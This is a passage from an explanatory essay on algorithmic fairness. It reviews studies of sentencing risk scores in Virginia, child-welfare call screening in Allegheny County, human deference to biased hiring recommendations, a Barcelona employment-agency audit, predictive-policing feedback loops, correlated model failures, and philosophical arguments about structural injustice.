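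Although the score did not include race, White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black defendants facing the same recommended sentence, mostly because of differences in prior incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the racial gap in sentencing widened statewide, though an auditor who examined only the score might have expected it to. One possible reason is that judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly without a score. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in the gap, of up to about 12% in relative sentence length.

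The racial gap in sentences did widen among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the recommendation, with Black defendants' sentences growing by about 17% relative to white defendants'. The scores explain part of this, but judges were also more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white. This part of the analysis is exploratory, but if it is right, judges' discretion reduced the score's effect on young defendants and increased its effect on Black defendants.

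A racial gap can also appear when each judge treats Black and white defendants alike. The economist Alex Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have the same low score, and judges used to release half of each group. One judge now follows every recommendation to release, and another ignores them and still releases half. If 80 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black ones come before the first judge, and the rest come before the second, the courts release 90 white defendants and 60 Black ones, a gap of 30 percentage points, even though neither judge treats the two groups differently.

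Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a second Virginia study, which covered more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. The study found that the recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chances of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes and 11% for fraud. It also found signs of discrimination against Black offenders. The incarceration findings are compatible with those of Stevenson and Doleac, who agree that people rated low-risk benefited but argue that other defendants fared worse as a result.

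The effect of Virginia's separate tool for sex offences was even harder to predict, and tests of the tool's accuracy or error rates would not have revealed it. The state designed the tool only to lengthen sentences, by raising the top of the recommended range for people with high scores. After courts adopted it, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points, and sentences became about 24% shorter. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that low scores made leniency less politically risky, because a judge could point to the score if the offender committed another crime. Several judges suggested this explanation to them.

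### Call screeners in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted two things about each child: whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would be in foster care within two years if it did. Screeners saw the higher of the two scores or, for a family with several children, the highest score of any child.

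Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool would have made alone if the county had investigated every child who scored 15 or more. They reported that the tool would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between Black and white children, and that the screeners had reduced it to 9. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, and their corrected figures are below.

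| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The disparity in the workers' decisions is much smaller than it would be if the tool decided alone, but the county has never let it do so, as the county itself says. The workers kept the tool's disparity from reaching families. The tool did little to reduce the disparity in the workers' own decisions, which hardly changed after the office adopted it.

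One weakness of the comparison is that the two policies differ in more than their treatment of race. At the chosen cut-off, relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of these children, while the workers investigated about 47%. This probably does not explain the result. The tool alone would have led to investigations of Black children 1.36 times as often as white children, compared with 1.16 times for the workers' decisions. In the original data, the workers also had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off that Cheng and colleagues tried. A more serious weakness is that a technical fault gave screeners wrong scores for some families until December 2017, whereas the researchers used corrected scores. Some of the recorded disagreements are therefore with scores that the screeners never saw.

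A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because children in one group may be in greater danger. The original paper reported that the tool would have been right more often than the workers (51.0% against 46.5%). With the corrected data the order reversed (48.4% against 50.4%), and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate. More data might not settle the question, because the decision affects the outcome used to measure accuracy. A family under investigation is more likely to have a child taken into care, so an investigation can make a high score look correct.

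Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to learn why workers departed from the score. The workers complained that the score took little account of what the caller had alleged. One wanted to drop a report with the maximum score of 20 because the child was already in custody, which left nothing for an investigator to do. Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families with long records in public services too high and those who could afford private ones too low. The county disputes part of this in its documentation, since receiving public benefits went with lower scores for 45% of families.

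Five caseworkers said they also took into account that people report Black families more readily. One described a white boy who needed nine root canals, whose dentist had known for five years that he was not getting treatment but never reported it. Others said they ignored race, and a supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool, so they suggest but do not prove why the workers disagreed with the score.

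The office may lose this ability to second-guess the score. In a study of a child abuse hotline, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers, who had done the job before the tool existed. As senior staff leave, the tool's influence could grow without anyone changing its code. But the study found no sign that experience affected decisions about Black and white children differently, so a more influential tool would not necessarily widen the racial gap.

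*Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, compared investigations with and without access to an algorithm's score. Access reduced the racial disparity among children with low scores. The tool seems to have offset a disparity in the workers' decisions, the reverse of Allegheny, where workers offset the tool's disparity. The researchers suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. They warn that the workers they spoke to cared about equality, and that workers with other beliefs or training might respond differently. Because the experiment varied access to the tool, it is better evidence about the tool's effect than a comparison with a policy nobody adopted. It does not show that seeing a high score would be equally helpful.

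### People screening CVs

Judges and social workers usually know something about a case that the model does not. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested people who had much less information. They recruited participants online in the United States and analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people. For each decision, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any decision that included this candidate. Each remaining decision therefore selected two people from one group and one from the other.

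The participants also saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system, but which the researchers had set themselves. In the "moderate" condition, the bias towards white candidates matched what the researchers had measured in three real language models. In the "severe" condition, the system recommended candidates of only one race. The researchers also tested each bias in the opposite direction. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

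| Recommendations shown | Favoured white candidates: system | Favoured white candidates: participants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

Without recommendations, participants treated the groups about equally. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants reproduced the bias almost exactly, whichever group it favored. They showed much resistance only when the bias was severe, and even then they followed the recommendations about nine times in ten. The recommendations still influenced some participants who rated them as poor.

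The experiment probably overstates how much recruiters would defer. Since the four good candidates were about equally qualified, a participant lost nothing by accepting the system's choice and might reasonably have used it to break a tie. Real applicants differ more, and recruiters face the consequences of a bad hire. Most participants were also not professionals, and none had colleagues to consult. But large employers do ask people to choose quickly among many similar CVs, and when candidates are tied, a small bias in a ranking can decide who gets an interview.

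The studies may disagree because the reviewers' circumstances differed. Virginia's judges wanted to show mercy to young defendants, which conflicted with the score. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's allegation, which the tool largely left out. Wilson's participants had no such aim or extra information, and they had little time. An employer or agency that relies on human review to correct a biased model should check whether its reviewers have information the model lacks and enough time to use it.

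Many rules on AI in important decisions only require a human to be involved. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, written by the researchers behind the CV experiment, argues that such rules fall short because people cannot adequately spot and correct the bias. One possible remedy is a test of people's unconscious associations between race and status. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The individual comparisons behind this figure were not statistically significant, so it justifies more research but not yet a training programme. Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers, also wants developers to reduce the bias in the systems themselves. "I don't want to place all the responsibility on people using AI," she says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring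 biases, study finds* (2025). The experiment supports her view, since participants with neutral recommendations chose about as evenly as participants with none.

### Seven stages in Barcelona

Each of these studies concerns one decision and one score that the researchers could see. Hiring usually involves several decisions, and the employer may not know how its software works. Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the auditing organisation Eticas examined such a case in *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026), the audit mentioned earlier. It covers Barcelona Activa, the city council's employment agency, which matches job seekers with employers.

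The audit divides the agency's work into seven stages. An employer sends in a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial platform. The platform returns profiles, the analyst picks a shortlist, and the employer interviews people and decides whom to hire. Unfairness could enter at any stage, and the agency keeps few of the records needed to find out where. It does not log analysts' keywords, the people a search left out, or the reasons for passing over a candidate. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody records whether they do.

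Galdón-Clavell had about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The shortlists were less balanced between women and men. The last column below shows the disparate impact ratio, which here is women's shortlisting rate divided by men's.

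| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

For mid-salary jobs, about 74 of every 1,000 women reached a shortlist, compared with about 95 of every 1,000 men. The ratio of 0.786 is just below the common warning level of 0.80, and with this many entries, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Women's profiles also went to vacancies that paid less, with an average minimum salary of €16,492 against €17,639 for men. This salary gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, so it is not only a result of women and men working in different industries.

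*Applied and Filtered* presents the contrast between equal hiring and unequal shortlists as its main evidence that auditing a model alone is not enough. An audit of overall selection rates, which the paper likens to the audits New York City requires for hiring tools, would have found nothing wrong. But the overall hiring figure measures the result of the whole process, including the choices of analysts and employers, and nobody outside the vendor has tested TalentClue by itself. The disparities emerged when Galdón-Clavell broke the same records down by salary and hours, which a purely technical auditor could also have done. Galdón-Clavell's audit is therefore better evidence against relying on averages than against testing models.

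The finding of equal hiring is uncertain because the agency's list of people hired is probably incomplete. The agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it hands over a shortlist.

The missing data also limit conclusions about the cause. The records contain nothing about candidates' skills, experience or detailed qualifications, and 24.0% of them do not give the candidate's gender. They do include level of education, and people with higher education reached shortlists 40 to 42% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because employers wanted people for junior jobs and analysts thought more educated candidates were overqualified. Women are the majority in several of the more educated groups, so a preference for less educated candidates would reduce women's chances even if everyone involved ignored gender. Without access to the vendor's matching method, Galdón-Clavell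 could not say how much of the disparity came from the software, the analysts or differences among the candidates.

The audit's most striking finding is that the data include no one aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. The reason is uncertain, and the audit offers several explanations, including that older people never registered, that searches excluded them, and that someone truncated the ages when preparing the dataset. Truncation seems the most likely, because discrimination usually leaves at least a few people in half a million entries, and candidates aged 46 to 55 had the highest shortlisting rate of any age group. Whatever the reason, the agency cannot currently show that it serves older workers.

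Candidates recorded as non-binary also reached shortlists less often than men, 3.51% of the time compared with 11.89%, and the agency forwarded none of them to employers. The gap in shortlisting is too large to be chance, although the data contain only 285 such entries, and some may belong to the same person. The lack of forwarded candidates is much weaker evidence of a disparity, because the agency forwarded only about 0.5% of entries even for Spanish candidates, the group it forwarded most. At that rate, it would typically forward one or two out of 285.

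The shortlisting gap between men and women also shrank, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented change to the software or attempt to close the gap. The overall shortlisting rate halved over the same period, from about 18% to 9%. That alone would have reduced the gap to a little over 3 points, so something else also changed, perhaps the mix of vacancies or the analysts' habits. Audits in 2017 and 2022 would have reached different conclusions about the same system. *Applied and Filtered* therefore recommends continuous monitoring. It also advises public agencies to make vendors disclose enough for an independent assessment before the agencies buy a system.

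### When decisions become data

Decisions also affect later predictions, because many models learn from records that earlier decisions created. Police patrols are the best-studied example. Officers mostly discover crime where they are, so a department that sends patrols where past crimes were recorded will add new records in the same places.

In 2018 Danielle Ensign and four co-authors worked out the consequences in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Two of them, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, also worked on the traps paper. The paper models PredPol, a commercial program that predicted where crime would occur, as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each district. Each day the police draw a ball, put it back and patrol the district of that colour. If the patrol finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

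Suppose two districts, A and B, have the same amount of crime, and a patrol in either has a 50% chance of finding a crime. The records, however, start with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The table shows the expected results of the next 100 patrols for a department that updates its records after the last one.

| | District A | District B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimes on record at the start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
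| Patrols sent | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Crimes found | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Records afterwards, uncorrected | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| New records counted under the correction | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Records afterwards, corrected | 72 | 52 | 58% |

Without the correction, A still has 60% of the records, and an officer checking the program would find that it had predicted the pattern of new crimes perfectly. In practice the share would vary a little by chance, but nothing would move it back towards half, so more data would only make the department more confident in a difference that does not exist.

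The result is worse when one district actually has slightly more crime. Suppose patrols find a crime 50% of the time in A and 40% of the time in B. A fair split, in proportion to crime, would give A five patrols for every four in B. Instead, each crime found in A leads to more patrols there, which find more crime. Ensign and her co-authors proved that in the long run A gets almost all the patrols. If the department always patrolled whichever district had more recorded crime, B would stop getting patrols at once.

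Their correction gives less weight to crimes found in the district that gets more patrols. When a patrol finds a crime, the program adds it to the records with a probability equal to the *other* district's share of the records. In the table, A has 60% of the records and B has 40%, so the program counts 40% of the 30 crimes found in A and 60% of the 20 found in B, or 12 from each. After about 1,000 patrols, A's share has fallen to roughly 53%, and it keeps moving towards half.

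The same method works when crime differs between the districts. Let *p* be A's share of the records, and let *a* and *b* be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in A and in B. On an average day, the corrected program adds

*p* × *a* × (1 − *p*) records for A and (1 − *p*) × *b* × *p* records for B.

Both expressions contain *p*(1 − *p*), so the new records accumulate in the ratio *a* to *b*, however uneven the old ones were. With chances of 50% and 40%, A ends up with five-ninths of the patrols, or about 56%. Crimes that residents report also help, because they do not depend on where the patrols are. Without the correction, though, these reports only weaken the feedback in the model.

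This remedy is technical. It changes how discoveries enter the program's data and does not require reforming the police. The department could keep its officers, its districts and the rest of its software as they were. As with the hospital algorithm, though, the diagnosis came from looking beyond the model, at how the police produce the records it learns from.

In the terms of Suresh and Guttag's scheme, the correction fixes the *sampling* (how often the police look in each district) but cannot fix the *measurement* (what officers do once they are there). If patrols in A stop and search twice as many people, or record minor offences that patrols in B ignore, then *a* will be larger than *b* even when residents of both districts break the law equally often. The corrected program would learn that difference and keep sending more patrols to A.

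The program also needs the probability that each district would get a patrol, which is easy to obtain in the model because the program itself sends the patrols. A hiring agency could in principle make a similar correction for candidates who seldom appear in its analysts' searches. Barcelona Activa cannot currently do this because it does not record which filters its analysts use or whom they exclude. It would have to change how its staff work before a technical correction was possible.

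## The argument that bias is systemic

Even the corrected patrol program could not account for how officers behave once they arrive. Critics who call bias systemic think most unfair models have a similar problem that no change to the model can fix. Their argument has roughly three premises and a conclusion.

1. Most of the disparity in a model's outputs comes from outside the model.
2. A whole arrangement can be unfair even if every part of it passes a fairness test.
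3. Correcting a model's outputs leaves the unjust conditions behind them in place.
4. So responsibility for the unfairness lies with the system.

Writers often run these steps together, but they need different evidence, and some have much better support than others.

### How much of the disparity comes from the data

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, tried to quantify the first premise. They used the records ProPublica obtained from Broward County, which contain 60,789 COMPAS scores from 1 to 10, and sorted the scores into high and low risk. Because the COMPAS model is a trade secret, they trained a logistic regression, a simple and common type of model, on these records as a stand-in. They then compared its predictions with the scores it was trained on.

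Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as other defendants to have a high-risk score in the records (a disparate impact ratio of 0.4821) and 2.66 times as likely to get a high-risk prediction from the regression (a ratio of 0.3755). Cofone and Khern-am-nuai conclude that 79.42% of the bias in the regression's output comes from the dataset and 20.58% from the model.

The 20.58% figure is how much the model increased the disparity already in the data, not the model's share of the final disparity. A ratio of 1 would mean no disparity, so the disparity is 1 − 0.4821 = 0.5179 in the data and 1 − 0.3755 = 0.6245 in the predictions. The difference, 0.1066, is 20.58% of 0.5179 and 17% of 0.6245, so the model accounts for 17% of the final disparity and the data for 83%. There is no single correct split, because it depends on how disparity is measured. Black defendants were 107% more likely to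 be rated high-risk in the data and 166% more likely in the predictions, and by that measure the data account for only 65%. Most of the disparity comes from the data by either measure.

A more important problem is that the regression learned to predict COMPAS's own scores, so the disparity in the dataset already includes any that COMPAS added. The figures therefore measure how much disparity one model learned from another, not how much came from policing, poverty or the courts, the subject of the first premise.

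The same article also includes a causal analysis, separate from the 79.42% result, that tests whether race affects a defendant's score or is only correlated with something else that does. If Black defendants in the records were younger on average, for example, and younger people got higher scores, age would explain part of the gap. The researchers used three methods to account for such differences. The first gives each person a weight. In this example, young Black defendants would count for less and young defendants of other races for more, until the groups had similar ages. The second pairs each Black defendant with a similar defendant of another race and discards people without a match. The third, a "causal forest", uses many decision trees to group people with similar characteristics and compares scores within each group. According to Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, Black defendants' scores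 were 12 to 19% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

All three methods assume that the records contain every important difference between the groups. The article says that the comparison controls for criminal history, socioeconomic status and location, but its list of variables includes age, sex, marital status and custody status, and not previous arrests, income or home address. This omission probably matters, because when Chouldechova adjusted for previous offences and a few other facts in the same county, the racial gap in wrong ratings shrank but did not disappear. The 12 to 19% is therefore better read as a gap that age, sex and legal status do not explain than as the effect of race alone.

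Comparing records with what they are meant to measure gives the first premise better support. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black people make up 29% of drug arrests in the United States but an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. A model that predicted drug arrests perfectly would reproduce that difference. The hospital software had a similar problem with medical spending. In cases like these, the disparity clearly begins outside the model, although how much of it does will depend on the label.

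The bias that a model adds still matters, even if it is the smaller part. A model optimized for accuracy can exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the records rate 60 of 100 people in one group as high-risk and 40 of 100 in another, and the model's only information about each person is their group. The model is most accurate if it rates everyone in the first group high-risk and nobody in the second. Its ratings then match the records 60% of the time, but the gap between the groups grows from 20 percentage points to 100. Real models use more information about each person, so they exaggerate less. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that an earlier study of American mortgage applications found that a model increased the existing racial bias by over 13%.

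A developer cannot defend this added disparity as a reflection of society, and can remove it without waiting for police reform. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also think that removing only the added disparity weakens some American lawyers' concern that correcting a model for race amounts to unlawful affirmative action, because the correction would not favour anyone compared with before the model existed.

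### Rejected by every employer

An employer's two tests can each be fair to women but unfair in combination, as an earlier example showed. The same can happen across unrelated employers.

Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 1,000 qualified women apply to the same three employers. Each employer uses a model that wrongly rejects 20% of each group. Each model's mistakes about men are independent of the others'. But all three models mark down the same feature of some women's CVs, such as a long career break, so they reject the same 200 women.

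| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by each employer | 200 | 200 |
| Total interviews offered | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Rejected by all three employers | 8 | 200 |

An auditor who checked each employer separately would find equal error rates and equal selection rates for men and women. Men and women also get the same number of interviews on average. But 200 women get no interviews, compared with 8 men (20% × 20% × 20% of 1,000), and a first interview is worth much more than a third to someone out of work.

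Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call it a "systemic failure" when every decision-maker fails the same person. To measure how concentrated the failures are, they divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that would occur if the failures were unrelated:

H = (share of people whom everyone fails) / (product of the separate failure rates).

In the example, H is 0.008/0.008 = 1 for men and 0.2/0.008 = 25 for women. The measure adjusts for accuracy, so a set of very accurate models can still have a high H.

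Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in another 2022 paper with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that an arbitrary rule may not wrong anyone when a single employer uses it, but becomes a moral problem when it shuts people out of a whole sector.

This supports the second premise as a matter of logic. How often it happens is a factual question, and the best evidence concerns commercial software rather than hiring. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses an audit of nine commercial systems from 2020 to 2022. The systems were three competing products for each of three tasks: reading emotions from faces, recognising spoken commands and judging whether a text was favourable. On one set of 2,000 recordings, the products from Microsoft, IBM and Google failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% respectively.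 If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than chance would predict on all eleven datasets.

Some of this excess may arise simply because certain cases are hard. Suppose half the recordings are clear and no system gets them wrong, while the other half are noisy and each system independently gets 40% of them wrong. Each system then fails on 20% of all recordings, and all three fail together on 3.2%, four times the 0.8% expected if their errors were unrelated. Toups and colleagues decided not to adjust for difficulty because cases that are hard for a machine may be easy for a person. They had no trouble labelling a random sample of the faces that all three products had misread, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

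Competition did little to help the people whom every product failed. When one company's system improved, cases that every product had got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only about 10% of the errors it fixed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's tool for judging the tone of a text corrected 303 of its earlier mistakes on one dataset, but none were cases that both rivals had also got wrong.

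Human decision-makers can be just as uniform. Toups and colleagues compared models for diagnosing skin conditions with board-certified dermatologists, and the dermatologists succeeded and failed on the same images more often than the models did. Replacing software with people would therefore not guarantee patients a useful second opinion. However, the models agreed with each other more on dark skin than on light skin, while the dermatologists agreed about equally on both. A second model would therefore have been less likely to give a different answer for patients with dark skin.

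One explanation for why different models fail the same people is that the models share components, such as training data. Bommasani and colleagues tested this with census records, training separate models to predict, for example, whether people had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one version of the experiment, they trained every model on data from the same people. In the other, they trained each model on data from different people in the same population. Sharing the data generally concentrated the failures on the same individuals, with some exceptions. Error rates were nearly identical in the two versions, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Comparing racial groups would not have helped much either, because the concentration was mostly on individuals and barely visible in the group averages.

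The same researchers expected an even stronger effect from sharing a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The results were mixed. Among models trained to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, those trained from scratch failed the same people more often than those built on a shared foundation model. The researchers suspect that the foundation model's much broader training data kept the models from learning the quirks of one photo collection. So a regulator could not assume, without checking, that employers who build on the same foundation model will reject the same applicants.

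More recent work covers the language models that employers increasingly use. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds large correlations between models, even in their mistakes, and warns that employers who rely on them may systematically screen out the same applicants. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in these models lead to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring, the pattern in the table above.

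Employers can also be worse off when they share a hiring algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that when firms compete for the same people, sharing an algorithm can make their hiring worse overall, even if that algorithm is more accurate than what each firm would otherwise use. This can happen because a second evaluation of an applicant is useful only if it can differ from the first. Each firm still has a reason to buy the most accurate product, so they may all choose the same one even though it makes their hiring worse overall.

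Being rejected everywhere can be fair. Bommasani and colleagues point out that law firms should all turn away someone who has not passed the bar exam, and that when there are more applicants than jobs, some people will not get one. The complaint applies to people whom everyone rejects by mistake or for an arbitrary reason. Even then, the remedy may still lie in the models, since vendors could retrain them or employers could deliberately choose products that make different mistakes. But a regulator or researcher with access to all the employers' decisions has to discover the problem first, because no single employer has the others' decisions.

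### Structural injustice

The premise that correcting outputs leaves unjust conditions in place owes most to the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. She used *structural injustice* for social processes that systematically threaten large categories of people with domination, or deprive them of the means to develop and use their abilities. These processes need not involve a wrongdoer. Young's example is Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer has bought her building. She cannot afford a flat near her job, so she spends her savings on a car to commute from further away, and then cannot pay the deposit on a new flat. She may end up homeless even though everyone she deals with obeys the law and follows normal business practice.

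Suppose a landlord uses a model to predict which tenants will fall behind on rent, and it correctly gives Sandy a poor score. Even if the developer equalised the model's error rates between women and men, or between any other groups, Sandy would still have nowhere to live.

In 2020 the philosopher Sina Fazelpour and the computer scientist Zachary Lipton connected this kind of problem to a debate about *ideal theory* in political philosophy. An ideal theorist describes a just world and treats any departure from it as an injustice to reduce. Fazelpour and Lipton thought that research on fair machine learning does the same on a small scale, by choosing a form of equality between groups, measuring the gap and shrinking it. They objected that you can't tell from the size of a gap how it arose or who ought to act. Narrowing the gap can also make people's lives worse. Amsterdam, for example, could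 have narrowed its gap by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants. *Non-ideal theory* starts instead from existing injustices and what particular people can do about them.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in 2022 that most fairness criteria come from theories of distributive justice, which concern who gets how much of some good. These criteria apply to a single allocation, such as one round of loans, so they don't account for the structures that determine who is in a position to qualify.

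These arguments leave it unclear what researchers should measure. Tang, London and colleagues (2026) offer an answer in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, a position paper that Kasirzadeh co-wrote. Fairness researchers usually compare people by *sensitive attributes* such as race and sex. Tang and colleagues argue that they should also use *social determinants*, which are conditions that people share because of where they live or which institutions they depend on, such as school funding or air quality. A postcode does not count because it is only a label for an area, not a condition that a government could improve, such as the quality of the schools there.

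Grouping people only by race and sex hides a lot of variation. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. A fairness test based on race and sex would treat all these women as one group.

Tang and colleagues found a similar difference in breast cancer screening, using about 54,000 screening records from an American hospital network. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later on average than white women in rich areas, although the network had one guideline for everybody. The researchers then simulated 10,000 first screenings in a poor area. With that area's usual screening ages, 1,367 came early enough to count as an early detection. With a rich area's ages, 1,461 did, about 7% more.

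The simulation counted a detection as early if a woman's first screening came no later than her cancer, so earlier screening would have shown some improvement whatever the data. The size of the gain is informative, but it depends on the assumption that women keep having reliable screenings afterwards. Tang and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim, and the study did not test whether better transport or more clinics would change when women get screened. The gap in screening ages is the stronger evidence, because it comes directly from the records and an audit by race and sex would have missed it.

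The paper also tries to prove that correcting for a sensitive attribute can create new injustice. In its model, a selective college takes applicants from a rich region and a poor one. Minority applicants are more concentrated in the poor region, where applicants of every race are less well prepared. The college reserves places for minority applicants. A majority applicant from the poor region, who went to the same bad schools as her minority neighbours, may then need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region.

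Suppose 200 minority and 800 majority applicants compete for 100 places, and the college reserves 40 for the minority. It admits 40/200 = 20% of minority applicants and 60/800 = 7.5% of majority applicants, so the minority's admission rate is 2.67 times as high. According to the theorem, the poor majority applicant can escape the higher cut-off only if there is some score that applicants from the rich region are at least 2.67 times as likely to reach as those from the poor region. She therefore faces the higher cut-off if they are never more than twice as likely to reach a score, but may escape it if they are four times as likely to reach one. Tang and colleagues call this a paradox because the quota becomes more likely to burden her as the regions become more equal.

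The paradox seems to depend on an unusual admissions rule. The theorem's formula fits a college that admits the same percentage of a racial group from each region, and so sets different cut-offs for rich and poor applicants of the same race. If the college had only one cut-off for each race, the poor majority applicant would never have the lower cut-off, however unequal the regions were. The model also assumes that, within a region, race has no effect on how well prepared applicants are. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out discrimination inside schools, but such discrimination is one of the main reasons to want a racial quota. The theorem is a fair warning that race can be a poor substitute for disadvantage, but it is much weaker evidence about actual admissions policies.

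Tang and colleagues distinguish area deprivation from the attributes in the usual tests because it belongs to a place rather than a person, and because governments can change it. Both points are true, but a sceptic could reply that deprivation can still be added to those tests like any other attribute. One of their own proposals, "Social Determinant Parity", would compare a model's predictions across levels of deprivation in much the same way as existing criteria compare them across races. Technical methods can therefore detect some structural injustice, but they cannot fund remedies such as a bus route to the clinic.

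So the third premise is correct, but it is a weaker objection to technical work than it sounds. Hardly anyone thinks a better risk score will end poverty. The premise counts against correcting a model only if people mistake the correction for a full solution, or if the correction delays something better. Kusner and Loftus have a similar worry, that a correction could hide the faults of a bad system, and critics would have to show case by case that this happens.

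### The camera and the forecast

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) use a thought experiment to argue that acting on data influenced by unjust conditions is wrong only in some cases. If such conditions influence nearly all social data, a broader objection might rule out acting on any of them.

Loi and colleagues imagine a city with two systems for deciding where to send police. One forecasts crime from past records, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to locate a violent crime that someone has just reported. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, because segregation and decades of underinvestment have left those neighbourhoods with more violent crime. Innocent residents there therefore face more mistaken stops under either system. Loi and colleagues expect most people to find the forecasting system more troubling, even if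 the city adjusts its forecasts until both systems have equal false positive rates.

Injustice helped cause the outputs of both systems, so that fact cannot explain the difference between them. Loi and colleagues propose testing instead whether the evidence would still be good evidence in a similar world without the injustice. A camera would still show who was at the scene. But if segregation and underinvestment had never concentrated crime in certain neighbourhoods, past crime there would predict little about future crime. The forecast fails the test, and the authors conclude that police should be more cautious about acting on it.

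Some forecasts pass this test. Pickpockets work in busy stations because of the crowds, and would do so even in a just society. Several nights of burglaries on one street are also a sign of more to come, whatever the neighbourhood's history. Loi and colleagues think that, among the inputs to tools like COMPAS, a credible threat made during the offence would pass, while a defendant's address or employment status would probably fail. Whether earlier convictions pass depends on why they predict new ones.

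The test gives a different answer when the decision is about helping someone. Suppose a drug works less well in patients with diabetes, and poverty has made diabetes more common in one group. Diabetes would reduce the drug's effect even in a just world, so doctors may consider it when the drug is scarce. Suppose instead that the drug works less well for poor patients because they cannot get to follow-up appointments. That evidence fails the test, and refusing them the drug would be hard to defend, but the same evidence is a strong reason to arrange transport. In general, Loi and colleagues think decision-makers should be cautious about punishing people on evidence that depends on injustice, and should treat such evidence as an additional reason to support them. This advice fits De Zwart's suggestion that Amsterdam use its technology to find people who were missing out on welfare.

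One objection is that nobody can know what a world without segregation would be like. Loi and colleagues reply that people routinely judge such questions with reasonable confidence. In a just society, an eyewitness could still recognise a fleeing suspect, while a postcode would probably be of little use in predicting a person's credit. This reply is convincing for simple cases but less so for earlier convictions, where criminologists would have to separate the effects of poverty, policing and individual temperament before anyone could apply the test.

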